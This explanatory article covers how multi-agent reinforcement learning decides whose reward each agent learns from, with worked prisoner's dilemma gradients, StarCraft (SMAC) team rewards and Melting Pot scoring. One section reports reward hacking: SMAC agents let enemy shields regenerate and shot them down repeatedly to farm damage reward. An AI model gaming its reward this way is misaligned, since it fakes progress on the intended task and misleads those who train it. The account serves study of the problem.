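# How multi-agent reinforcement learning libraries and benchmarks decide whose reward an agent learns from

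## One set of weights, two possible objectives

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in one environment. The programs may be units in a battle game, merchants in a simulated market or copies of a language model playing against each other. Each one receives rewards, numbers that score how things are going, and training changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely.

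Often one neural network chooses the actions of all the agents. When training adjusts that network because of what one agent did, it can count only that agent's reward or the rewards of the whole group, a choice that does not arise with a single learner. The two options can produce opposite behaviour in the same game. Researchers do not always choose between them deliberately, because the format in which a benchmark returns its rewards, or a line in a configuration file, may already determine which one is used.

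### Policies, returns and gradients

In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the observation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, usually written $\theta$. The probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ after observation $o$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$.

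An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Most systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

Policy-gradient methods train the network by playing episodes, recording the actions it took, and then making each of those actions somewhat more or less likely. For a single agent with expected return $J(\theta)$, and leaving discounting aside, the rule is

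$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big].$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient, the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many episodes. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the change in the weights that would make the action $a_t$ more likely. The number in front of it, $A_t$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage of greater magnitude changes the weights more.

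REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, uses the return in place of the advantage. Subtracting the expected return reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. Methods differ in how they estimate the expected return. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, train a second network to predict it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, play the same game several times from one random seed and subtract the average return of the other plays. Neither technique determines whose rewards go into the return.

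### Why several agents run on one network

A shared policy is one set of weights that chooses the actions of several agents, each from its own observation. The agents can still act differently because their observations usually differ, and designers often add each agent's index to its observation so that the network can distinguish between them. Training pools the experience of all the agents, so an episode with ten agents provides ten streams of experience for the same weights.

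Agents usually share weights for efficiency. Yu and colleagues do so wherever the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, and report that it speeds up learning, in line with earlier work. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that sharing can fail when several different joint behaviours all earn high reward, and proves that policy-gradient methods with a separate policy per agent reach an optimal solution in such cases. Suppose two agents see the same thing, have the same two actions available, and score only if they choose different ones. If they share a policy that picks the first action with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half, whereas two separate policies can succeed every time.

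That is a limit on what shared weights can express. The rest of this section concerns what they are trained towards.

### One reward function, or one for each agent

The literature describes multi-agent problems with two formal models, and the reward function is where they differ.

The first model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Yu and colleagues define it by a set of states, a set of actions, an observation function that gives agent $i$ its local view $o_i$ of the state $s$, a rule for how states change, the number of agents $n$, the discount $\gamma$, and a single reward function $R(s, A)$. The joint action $A = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists every agent's action. Every agent receives the same team reward $R(s, A)$, and the shared policy has one objective, the expected discounted sum of that reward. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a widely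 used set of small battles, fits this model.

The second model is the general-sum Markov game. It keeps the states, actions and observations but has a reward function $R_i(s, A)$ for each agent, so two agents can receive different rewards at the same step. "General-sum" means that the rewards need not add up to any fixed total, so one agent's gain may lower the others' rewards, raise them, or leave them unchanged. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) uses this model for a suite of games that gives each player an individual reward and scores a group by its per-capita return, the mean of the individual returns.

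A Dec-POMDP is the special case of a Markov game in which all the $R_i$ are equal. Scalarisation can turn any Markov game into a Dec-POMDP by reducing the individual rewards to one number, usually their sum or average. In Yu and colleagues' football experiments, for example, each player has its own detailed reward, but every player trains on the sum. The training curves alone don't show that individual rewards ever existed.

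When the $n$ agents in a Markov game share a policy, there are $n$ returns but only one set of weights, so there is no single obvious objective. How the returns should change the weights depends on the reward assignment, which is the rule for which rewards count towards the training of which agent's actions.

### Two updates for the same weights

Write $G_i$ for agent $i$'s return in an episode, and $\ell_i$ for the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions agent $i$ took. The change $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ then makes agent $i$'s behaviour in that episode more likely. The first update weights each agent's actions by its own return:

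$$g_{\text{own}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_i \, \nabla_\theta \ell_i \,\big].$$

The second weights every agent's actions by the return of the whole group:

$$g_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_j\Big) \nabla_\theta \ell_i \Big].$$

We call training with the first rule selfish training and training with the second prosocial training. Using the group's mean instead of its sum divides the second update by $n$ but doesn't change its direction.

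Both rules are in current use. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the first rule, averaged over agents, for simulated merchants who share a neural network and earn separate incomes. Piche and colleagues compare the two rules for language models and describe them as the same algorithm apart from the reward function. In *MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the environment supplies only a team reward, and the training code computes one advantage per step and applies it to every active agent's action.

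It is easy to assume that the first rule already serves the group. It adds up a gradient for each agent, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the total ought to be the gradient of the summed return. The mistake lies in what each per-agent gradient measures. Imagine for a moment that every agent had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, and let $V_i(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ be agent $i$'s expected return. The term $\mathbb{E}[G_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i]$ is the derivative of $V_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ alone. It says how agent $i$'s return would change if agent $i$ changed its behaviour and nobody else did. But the weights are shared, so everybody else does change. The true gradient of the summed return contains a derivative for every pair of agents:

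$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j} V_j(\theta, \dots, \theta) = \sum_{i}\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial V_j}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The first sum on the right is $g_{\text{own}}$. It omits the double sum, which contains the effects of each agent's behaviour on the other agents' returns. *Breaking the mold* (2024) writes out the full gradient for two agents that share one network. In that gradient, each agent's value multiplies the log-probability terms of both agents' actions.

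Vadori and colleagues prove that the first rule, on average, amounts to starting all agents on the current policy, picking one at random, and taking a step that improves that agent's individual reward while the others stay unchanged. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for symmetric two-player games in which both players use the same weights. Differentiating one player's return through both players' actions gives an update proportional to the one for the summed return. A training script could therefore use only one agent's reward and still be prosocial, if it multiplies that reward by the log-probabilities of both agents' actions.

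Aghajohari and colleagues deliberately included this term in their algorithm. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with it cooperated in the first round and then copied the opponent's last move. Agents trained without it also copied the opponent's last move but defected in the first round, so two of them playing each other would never cooperate.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one shared probability

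The smallest game that separates the two updates is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs are standard, and *Skill Issue* (2026) uses them to test language models. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

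Let one shared policy play both sides. With nothing to observe, it reduces to a single number $p$, the probability of cooperating. To find the own-return update, give the players separate probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the moment. Player 1's expected reward is

$$V_1 = 3p_1p_2 + 5(1-p_1)p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 1 - p_1 + 4p_2 - p_1p_2.$$

Its derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $-1 - p_2$. When both probabilities are set back to $p$, each agent's own-return gradient is $-(1+p)$. This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so selfish training lowers the probability of cooperation from any starting point until the policy always defects.

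The summed-return gradient adds the effect of player 1's choice on player 2's return. By symmetry, that effect equals the derivative of $V_1$ with respect to $p_2$, which is $4 - p$. The total per agent is $-(1+p) + (4-p) = 3 - 2p$. This is positive for all $p$ between 0 and 1, so prosocial training raises $p$ until the policy always cooperates.

At $p = 0.5$ the two gradients are $-1.5$ and $+2$, and the sampled episodes show why. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, so each player's expected reward is 2.25 and the pair's is 4.5.

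| What the agent did | What the other did | Own reward | Advantage from own reward | Summed reward | Advantage from summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 3 | +0.75 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Cooperated | Defected | 0 | −2.25 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Defected | Cooperated | 5 | +2.75 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Defected | Defected | 1 | −1.25 | 2 | −2.5 |

Selfish and prosocial training use the same episodes, network and learning algorithm. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, selfish training most strongly reinforces the defector's action and most strongly discourages the cooperator's. Prosocial training gives both actions the same small positive weight, so their effects cancel on average. The remaining contrast, between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, favours cooperation.

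The own-return calculation holds the other player's policy fixed, even though both players use the same network. Suppose one training step lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.4. If only one player changed, that player's expected reward would rise from 2.25 to 2.40. Because both change, each player's expected reward falls to 2.04. Every further step repeats the error, until both players always defect and each receives a reward of 1.

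A real network would compute $p$ rather than store it directly, typically by passing a score through a sigmoid. The sigmoid multiplies both gradients by $p(1-p)$, which slows learning when $p$ is near 0 or 1 but cannot change the sign of either gradient.

The prosocial result depends on the payoffs. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) states that in the repeated form of the game, the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs must add up to less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Here $5 + 0$ is less than $6$, and the difference of 1 equals the summed-return gradient at $p = 1$. If the lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the gradient there would be negative, and prosocial training would converge to a policy that sometimes defects.

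An intermediate rule credits each agent's actions with that agent's own return plus $w$ times the other's. The gradient is then $-(1+p) + w(4-p)$. With $w = 0.5$ this equals $1 - 1.5p$, and training stops at $p = 2/3$, a policy that neither pure rule would reach.

Repeated games allow more outcomes, because a player can punish defection in a later round, but in practice the own-return update still tends towards defection. Aghajohari and colleagues report that standard learners maximising their own return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma typically defect unconditionally, and that training both players on the collective return leads to constant cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained several open-source language models on their own rewards in three social dilemmas (games where individual incentives work against the group), and in all three the average reward fell to the level of greedy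 play.

The summed return is still not the right choice in general. A policy that always cooperates earns 0 against a stranger who defects. Aghajohari and colleagues reject reward sharing as a complete solution on roughly these grounds, because they want agents that give an opponent a reason to cooperate. The own-return update can sensibly be interpreted as a search for equilibrium. Vadori and colleagues show that, in games where every profitable deviation also raises some underlying measure of skill, sufficiently improving updates of this kind lead to what they call a shared equilibrium, a policy from which no randomly chosen agent could gain by deviating alone. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, with the probability of defecting as the "skill". Such an equilibrium may be just what a modeller wants when simulating a market of competing merchants, but it probably isn't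 when training a team of robots.

### Identical rewards and opposed rewards

When all agents receive identical rewards, the choice does not change the direction of the update, because the summed return is $n$ times the individual return. The factor $n$ acts like a larger learning rate, and it disappears in code that normalizes advantages. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly notes that equal rewards give every agent the same value function in methods that learn action values.

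The updates also agree on average when the agents do not affect each other's returns, but the update from the summed return is noisier. It weights each action by a sum that includes $n - 1$ returns the action did not influence, so training needs more episodes to average them out. This is a form of the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which agent's actions caused a shared outcome. It gives a practical reason to keep rewards separate even when the agents' interests do not conflict.

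Zero-sum games are the opposite extreme. The players' returns sum to zero in every episode, whatever they do, so the prosocial update has no differences in return to learn from. Aghajohari and colleagues derive this as a corollary of their result on shared weights. The own-return update still works, because it makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as self-play, in which one policy plays both sides and each side treats the other as part of its environment. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. According to the overview, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can cycle in general-sum games.

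The signal can also vanish because of an implementation detail. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse a set-up in which a language model writes one answer and the training code scores it twice, once as each player in a zero-sum game. If both scores enter the same normalisation group, the two advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel exactly because they multiply the same log-probability. The result is narrow, as the researchers point out, and does not apply to ordinary self-play, where the two sides produce separate moves.

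### Where the choice enters the code

A reward passes through several pieces of software, often written by different people, before it affects the weights. Any piece can change how rewards are assigned to agents.

The environment's author first decides whether each step returns one reward for the team or one for each agent. A wrapper, which is a layer of code between the environment and the learner that alters what passes through, can then replace each individual reward with a team reward in a line or two. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) defines teams the same way, with agents keeping their individual observations and actions while only the reward function changes. The substitution is hard to notice from outside because the network's inputs and outputs look the same before and after.

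The training code then turns rewards into advantages. It can compute a separate advantage for each agent, sum the rewards first, or, as Zou and colleagues do, compute one advantage and apply it to every agent.

The last point is the policy mapping, the function that determines which policy controls each agent and learns from its experience. In RLlib, a widely used training library, the user supplies this function as a setting. Mapping every agent to one policy makes the agents share weights, but not necessarily rewards. If individual rewards reach the learner unchanged, the policy gets the own-return update, which weights each agent's actions by that agent's return. Vadori and colleagues rely on this separation. They note that, of three training approaches in an earlier paper on cooperative control, only parameter sharing did not require agents to share a reward.

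The order of these stages limits what a user can change. A user can add separate rewards into a team reward at any later stage, but can't recover the separate rewards from the total alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a total of 5 doesn't show which player defected. If the environment returns only the total, a user who wants individual rewards has to change the environment or reconstruct the rewards from other information about the game.

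## StarCraft benchmarks: one reward for the whole team

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) returns only the team's total reward, so by default every algorithm that researchers run on it learns from that reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC when most papers on cooperative agents used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. SMAC became a popular test of new algorithms.

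### Many actions in, one number out

SMAC uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players also gather resources and build armies. Each scenario is a battle between two armies. A separate learning agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy units. An agent observes units within a distance of nine and can attack enemies within a distance of six. It can also move in four directions or stop, and medical units heal allies instead of attacking. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Researchers compare algorithms by win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues treat the battles as a Dec-POMDP and run all the agents on one network.

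WhiRL's *SMAC*, the public code from the Oxford group behind the benchmark, includes an example program that runs a map with eight marines. At each step, the program passes a list of eight actions, one per marine, to `env.step(actions)`. The function returns a single number as the reward, along with a flag for the end of the battle and some extra information. The program adds the reward to a running total for the episode.

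XuanCe, a reinforcement learning library, wraps SMAC so that each step returns a dictionary with one reward per agent, but the wrapper copies SMAC's single team reward into every entry. A user who saw only the format could easily mistake these for individual rewards.

### What the default reward counts

At each step the team earns one point for every point of damage it deals, 10 points for every enemy it kills, and 200 points if it wins the battle. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this out as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

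$$R = \sum_{e} \Delta h_e + 10K + 200W.$$

Here $\Delta h_e$ is the health that enemy $e$ lost during the step, $K$ is the number of enemies that died, and $W$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. Some units also have shields, which attackers must remove before they can reduce health, and damage to shields counts too.

SMAC then rescales the points so that a perfect battle is worth about 20 on every map. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight reimplementation of the benchmark, gives the rule. For $m$ enemies with $H$ health and shield points between them, the reward is

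$$r = \frac{20R}{H + 10m + 200}.$$

Neither formula has a term for allied units, so by default the team loses no reward when an ally takes damage or dies. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in cooperative learning, describes the flags that control this. The original reward function has `reward_only_positive` on. With it off, the team loses reward for damage to allies, and each allied death subtracts the kill bonus multiplied by `reward_negative_scale`. With a scale of 1, allied and enemy lives count equally. With 0.5, an allied life counts half as much as an enemy's, and with 0, allied losses don't affect the reward.

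By default, a marine team that wins with one survivor therefore gets the same undiscounted return as a team that wins without losing a unit. Allied deaths affect the return only indirectly, because a dead unit can't deal any more damage and the team is more likely to lose without it.

SMAC also has a sparse option, which gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the default reward in every scenario so that comparisons are fair, but the SMAC version in DI-engine, another reinforcement learning library, subtracts the team's own health losses from the damage it deals and awards 20 points per kill. Two papers that report training "on SMAC" can therefore have used different rewards. These versions differ in which events count, but all of them give the whole team a single reward.

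### One hit on the three-marine map

The SMAC map 3m has three allied marines fight three enemy marines. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a marine has 45 hit points and removes 6 with each attack. Marines have no shields, so the enemies' health adds up to 135 points. The three kill bonuses add 30 and the win bonus adds 200, for a maximum of 365 points. Each point is therefore worth $20/365 \approx 0.055$.

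Suppose one marine hits an enemy while the second walks away and the third stands still. The hit is worth 6 points, and all three marines receive the scaled reward of about 0.33 for that step. An enemy has 45 health points, so killing it takes eight hits. The eighth removes the last 3 points and earns the kill bonus.

| What happens during the step | Points | Reward credited to each marine |
|---|---|---|
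| One marine hits an enemy | 6 | 0.33 |
| Two marines each hit an enemy | 12 | 0.66 |
| One marine lands the eighth hit and kills an enemy | 13 | 0.71 |
| One marine kills the last enemy and wins the battle | 213 | 11.67 |

Even a marine that never fired receives the full win bonus of 10.96, which is more than half of the return from a won battle.

### Selfish units and sacrificial ones

A reward of 0.33 doesn't show which marine fired. To train selfish marines, a user has to rewrite SMAC's reward function or write a wrapper that infers what each marine did from the units' health and actions.

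Such a wrapper is hard to write. A marine that has chosen to attack may still be waiting for its weapon to reload, so the list of actions doesn't show which shots landed. When two marines hit the same enemy in the same step, the designer has to decide who gets the kill bonus. Medical units do no damage, so an individual reward for damage would give them nothing for keeping the others alive. Wrappers that handle these cases differently would produce different games.

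Some battle games do reward agents individually. The Farama Foundation, which maintains many of the field's environments, distributes one called Battle, with 81 agents on each side. An agent that attacks an opponent earns 0.2 by default, and its neighbours earn nothing for it. According to the documentation, this makes coordination difficult.

Because SMAC gives the whole team one reward, a unit can learn to sacrifice itself. In one invented plan for the three-marine map, a marine walks ahead, draws the enemy's fire, lands two hits and dies, and the other two win. In another, the same marine hangs back and lands five hits, but the team kills only one enemy, does no other damage, and loses. The team's return is 20 under the first plan and 3.01 under the second, so training on the team reward favours the sacrifice. The battle continues after the marine dies, and the rewards the team earns then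 still count towards the return for the marine's earlier actions.

If each marine instead earned a reward only for its own damage, at the same scale, the marine in question would get 0.66 for the sacrifice and 1.64 for hanging back, so it would learn to hang back. This result depends on leaving the win bonus out of the individual reward. If every marine also received the full bonus, the sacrifice would again be the better plan, even for a marine maximizing only its own reward.

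### The cost of sharing credit

In the earlier example, the marine that walked away received the same 0.33 reward as the marine that fired. This credit assignment problem gets harder as the team grows. On the map with 27 allied and 30 enemy marines, one hit adds about 0.065 to the team's reward, and each agent has to distinguish the effect of its own hit from those of up to 26 teammates.

The team reward can also produce what researchers call a lazy agent, one that learns to do little. Suppose two marines already win most battles while the third stands behind them. The third receives the full team reward for every win. Its first attempts to join in are clumsy and make the team lose more often, so training makes further attempts less likely. It may never learn to fight well, even though that would make the team stronger.

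Much of the work on SMAC is about deriving a better learning signal for each agent from the single team reward. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) compares four algorithms. Three learn action values, which are estimates of the return that will follow if an agent takes a given action, and the fourth is a policy-gradient method.

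**Independent Q-learning (IQL)** does not divide credit among the agents. Each agent learns an action value $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$ from its own observations and actions, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Despite the name, agents on SMAC all learn from the same team reward, not from individual rewards. Rashid and colleagues point out that the method may not converge, because each agent's estimates keep shifting as the others learn and explore.

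**Value decomposition networks (VDN)** learn one value for the whole team and require it to be a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o_i, a_i).$$

Training fits $Q_{\text{tot}}$ to the team's rewards, much like a regression that estimates how much each agent's action contributes to the total. If the team tends to earn more when the first marine fires, whatever the others do, training raises the first marine's term for firing. Each agent then picks the action that maximises its own term, and together these choices maximise the sum.

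**QMIX** replaces the sum with a second neural network, which combines the agents' values in a way that can depend on the full state of the battle. The designers restrict it so that raising any $Q_i$ can never lower $Q_{\text{tot}}$:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

This is enough for each agent to choose its own best action without consulting the others. The full state is available only in training, so in battle each agent acts on what it has observed.

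**Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA)** train a central network to estimate the team's return $Q$ for the state $s$ and everyone's actions. To find agent $i$'s advantage, the algorithm holds the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed and subtracts the average over the actions that agent $i$ might have taken:

$$\hat{A}_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a', a_{-i}).$$

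If a marine's action makes no difference to the team's expected return, its advantage is close to zero, even when a teammate scores a kill in the same step.

VDN, QMIX and COMA all require a team reward. Each learns one team value from a single stream of rewards, and Rashid and colleagues study only settings in which all agents maximise a joint reward. If an environment gives each agent a different reward, the user would have to combine the rewards before applying any of the three methods as designed. Summing them makes the training prosocial.

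VDN and QMIX compute a separate term $Q_i$ for each agent, but they train these terms on the team's shared reward. $Q_i$ does not estimate agent $i$'s own return, because SMAC has no individual returns. In VDN, only the sum of the terms has to match the data, so adding 5 to every value for one marine and subtracting 5 from every value for another would fit equally well and lead to the same actions.

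### The 2019 results

Samvelyan and colleagues tested all four algorithms on 14 maps with the default reward. They also tested a simple script that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then attack the next. The figures below are percentages of test battles won. For the learning algorithms, they are medians over independent training runs, taken at the best point near the end of training.

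| Map | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (5 allies, 5 enemies) | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z (8 allies, 8 enemies) | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| bane_vs_bane (24 allies, 24 enemies) | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m (27 allies, 30 enemies) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 (10 allies, 12 enemies) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor (6 allies, 24 enemies) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

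On 3s5z, independent Q-learning won 10% of battles, VDN 84% and QMIX 97%. All three learned from the same team reward, so the gap comes from how the algorithms used it. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to the central value that VDN and QMIX divide among the agents. The experiment didn't include units that each learned from their own reward, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse.

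COMA has the most explicit method for isolating an agent's contribution, but its low scores are weaker evidence about credit assignment than they look, because it learns only from new battles while the other three methods reuse thousands of old ones. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the low scores to this difference in sample efficiency. Dividing the credit also doesn't always help. On bane_vs_bane, with 24 agents, independent Q-learning easily found a winning strategy, while the other methods' results varied widely between runs.

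These numbers are now out of date. Yu and colleagues later obtained strong results on SMAC with a standard policy-gradient method, and by 2022 the best algorithms won almost every battle. The game has also changed, and WhiRL warns users not to compare results from the current version of StarCraft II with those in the original paper.

### Agents that let the enemy recover

The best-known failure of SMAC's reward involves the Protoss, a faction whose shields grow back when nobody attacks them. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, Samvelyan recalls that agents learned to exploit this. Instead of killing a Protoss unit when they could, they let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again, earning the damage reward each time.

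A Protoss unit called a stalker has 80 shield points. If a team strips the shield three times, letting it regenerate in between, it earns 240 points before scaling, compared with 200 for winning the battle. Discounting and the time limit reduce what the team gains this way, but it can still collect the win bonus if it leaves itself enough time to win.

This problem comes from the choice of events that earn points, not from sharing the reward across the team. Damage was meant to be a proxy for progress towards winning, but because shields regenerate, a team can do unlimited damage without making progress. A single agent commanding the whole army would benefit from the same trick, and so would units that each earned points only for their own damage. The sparse reward, which every agent also shares, doesn't have this loophole.

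The default setting, `reward_only_positive`, may have made things worse. *UneVEn* reports that it keeps rewards positive by taking an absolute value, so the team can be rewarded when an enemy gains health as if the enemy had lost it. If so, the team could earn 80 points while a stalker's shield grows back and another 80 for removing it again. With the flag off, the team would lose 80 points as the shield grew back and regain them by removing it, for a total of zero. *UneVEn* found that VDN and QMIX did better on some maps with the flag off, and hypothesizes that the absolute value is the reason.

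Dharna and colleagues mention that a patch later closed the exploit. But regeneration still affects the scores. *SMAClite*, which reproduces SMAC's default configuration, warns that a team's return can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate.

### What the successors kept

*SMACv2* (2022) showed that a policy given only the current time step, with no information about the battle, could still win a fair share of battles on many SMAC maps. The armies and starting positions varied so little that agents could memorise a sequence of moves, so a high win rate on those maps is poor evidence that the units were responding to one another. To fix this, SMACv2 generates scenarios at random, drawing each army's unit types from fixed probabilities, and tests agents on battles they have not seen. It is still a cooperative benchmark with one reward for the team.

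*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) changed much more but kept the team reward. A cliff divides its map in half, and units can cross only by two bridges. Five marines can win either by killing a group of three, five or eight enemy marines or by reaching a beacon, and each battle ends as soon as they do either. Unlike SMAC's default, the reward penalises the team for lost health and lost units. The team gains 25 for reaching the beacon and 10 for killing all the enemies, and loses 10 if all five marines die and 15 if time runs out.

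The beacon task has the same credit problem. The reward for approaching the beacon depends on the average movement of the living marines, so if one of five walks towards it while the others stand still, each of the five receives one fifth of the reward that the walker's progress would earn alone. When one marine reaches the beacon, they all receive the reward of 25.

Panda and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO with one agent per marine, and also trained a single agent that commanded all five marines. When the beacon was no closer than the enemy, all three methods mostly ran out of time, and combat wins were rare even when the marines outnumbered the enemy. With the beacon nearby, MAPPO improved the most. Poor division of credit among agents can't fully explain the timeouts, because the single agent also ran out of time and had no teammates to share credit with.

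## Melting Pot: a reward for each player, a score for the group

SMAC adds up a team's points before any agent receives a reward. Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games from DeepMind, gives each player its own reward and averages these rewards only when grading the agents. The benchmark's rules allow an agent to learn from its own reward or from everyone's, so anyone who trains on it has to choose.

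### Agents under test and the strangers they meet

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test whether agents can deal with others they have never met. They call the physical part of each game, meaning its map, objects and rules, the substrate. Formally, the substrate is a general-sum Markov game for $N$ players, each of whom sees only part of the map. The agents under test are the focal population. The background population consists of bots that the designers trained beforehand, often with special rewards to teach them a particular habit, such as never helping. A scenario is a substrate in which focal agents control some of the players and bots control the rest.

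Researchers can train agents on a substrate for as long as they like, but not against the bots. The 2021 release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Some scenarios put one or a few focal agents among a majority of bots ("visitor mode"), and others add a few bots to a mostly focal group ("resident mode").

The players' individual rewards can still be equal. In King of the Hill, where two teams of four fight over the centre of the map, every member of a team earns 1 for each step that the team controls the hill. Teammates receive equal amounts as separate rewards, much as in XuanCe's wrapper for SMAC. In most of the other games, any two players can earn different amounts.

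### Whose returns the score counts

Let $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ list the policies in the $N$ seats. Player $i$'s individual return, $R_i(\pi)$, is the total reward that player can expect over an episode. The per-capita return is then

$$\bar{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\pi).$$

In a scenario, the score averages over the focal players only. Write $c_i = 1$ if a focal agent sits in seat $i$ and $c_i = 0$ if a bot does, and let $m$ be the number of focal agents. The focal per-capita return is then

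$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi)\big],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over random draws of agents and bots from their populations.

The score leaves out the bots' returns, so the best training objective for a high score depends on how many focal agents there are. With one focal agent among bots, the score is that agent's own return, which is what selfish training maximises. With no bots, the score is the mean return of everyone in the game, which is what prosocial training maximises. In between, an agent raises the score by helping other focal agents but gets no credit for helping bots. The designers don't tell researchers in advance how many of the players will be focal agents.

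*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) does not use the total return of all the players as its score, because in a zero-sum game that total is always zero and could not rank anyone. During training, "anything goes" as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. Researchers can keep the rewards separate, add them up, or let agents see one another's rewards, and Melting Pot scores all the resulting agents with the same formula.

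### Apples and a dirty river

Clean Up is a game for seven players on a map with an orchard and a river. A player earns 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for any other action. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. As the river gets dirtier, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean only a small patch of river in front of them at a time, and they must leave the orchard to do it. They can also zap each other, which removes the victim for 50 of the game's 1,000 steps.

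Suppose a spell of cleaning makes $b$ extra apples grow, which the seven players share equally, but the cleaner misses $c$ apples that it would have picked and that now go to waste. Cleaning changes the cleaner's own return by $b/7 - c$ and the group's total by $b - c$. With $b = 14$ and $c = 5$, the cleaner loses 3 and the group gains 9. Whenever $b$ is between $c$ and $7c$, selfish training discourages cleaning, while prosocial training encourages it.

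If every player pursues only its own reward, nobody cleans, the apples stop growing and everyone earns nothing. Agents have difficulty learning a way out of that state because one cleaner can't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow quickly. An agent that tries cleaning while the others stay in the bare orchard may see no reward.

### Selfish and prosocial agents in 2021

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a long-established policy-gradient method; V-MPO, a newer method that was among the best on single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, which was designed specifically for games with several agents. They trained a selfish and a prosocial version of each, and left the prosocial versions out of the comparison on zero-sum games.

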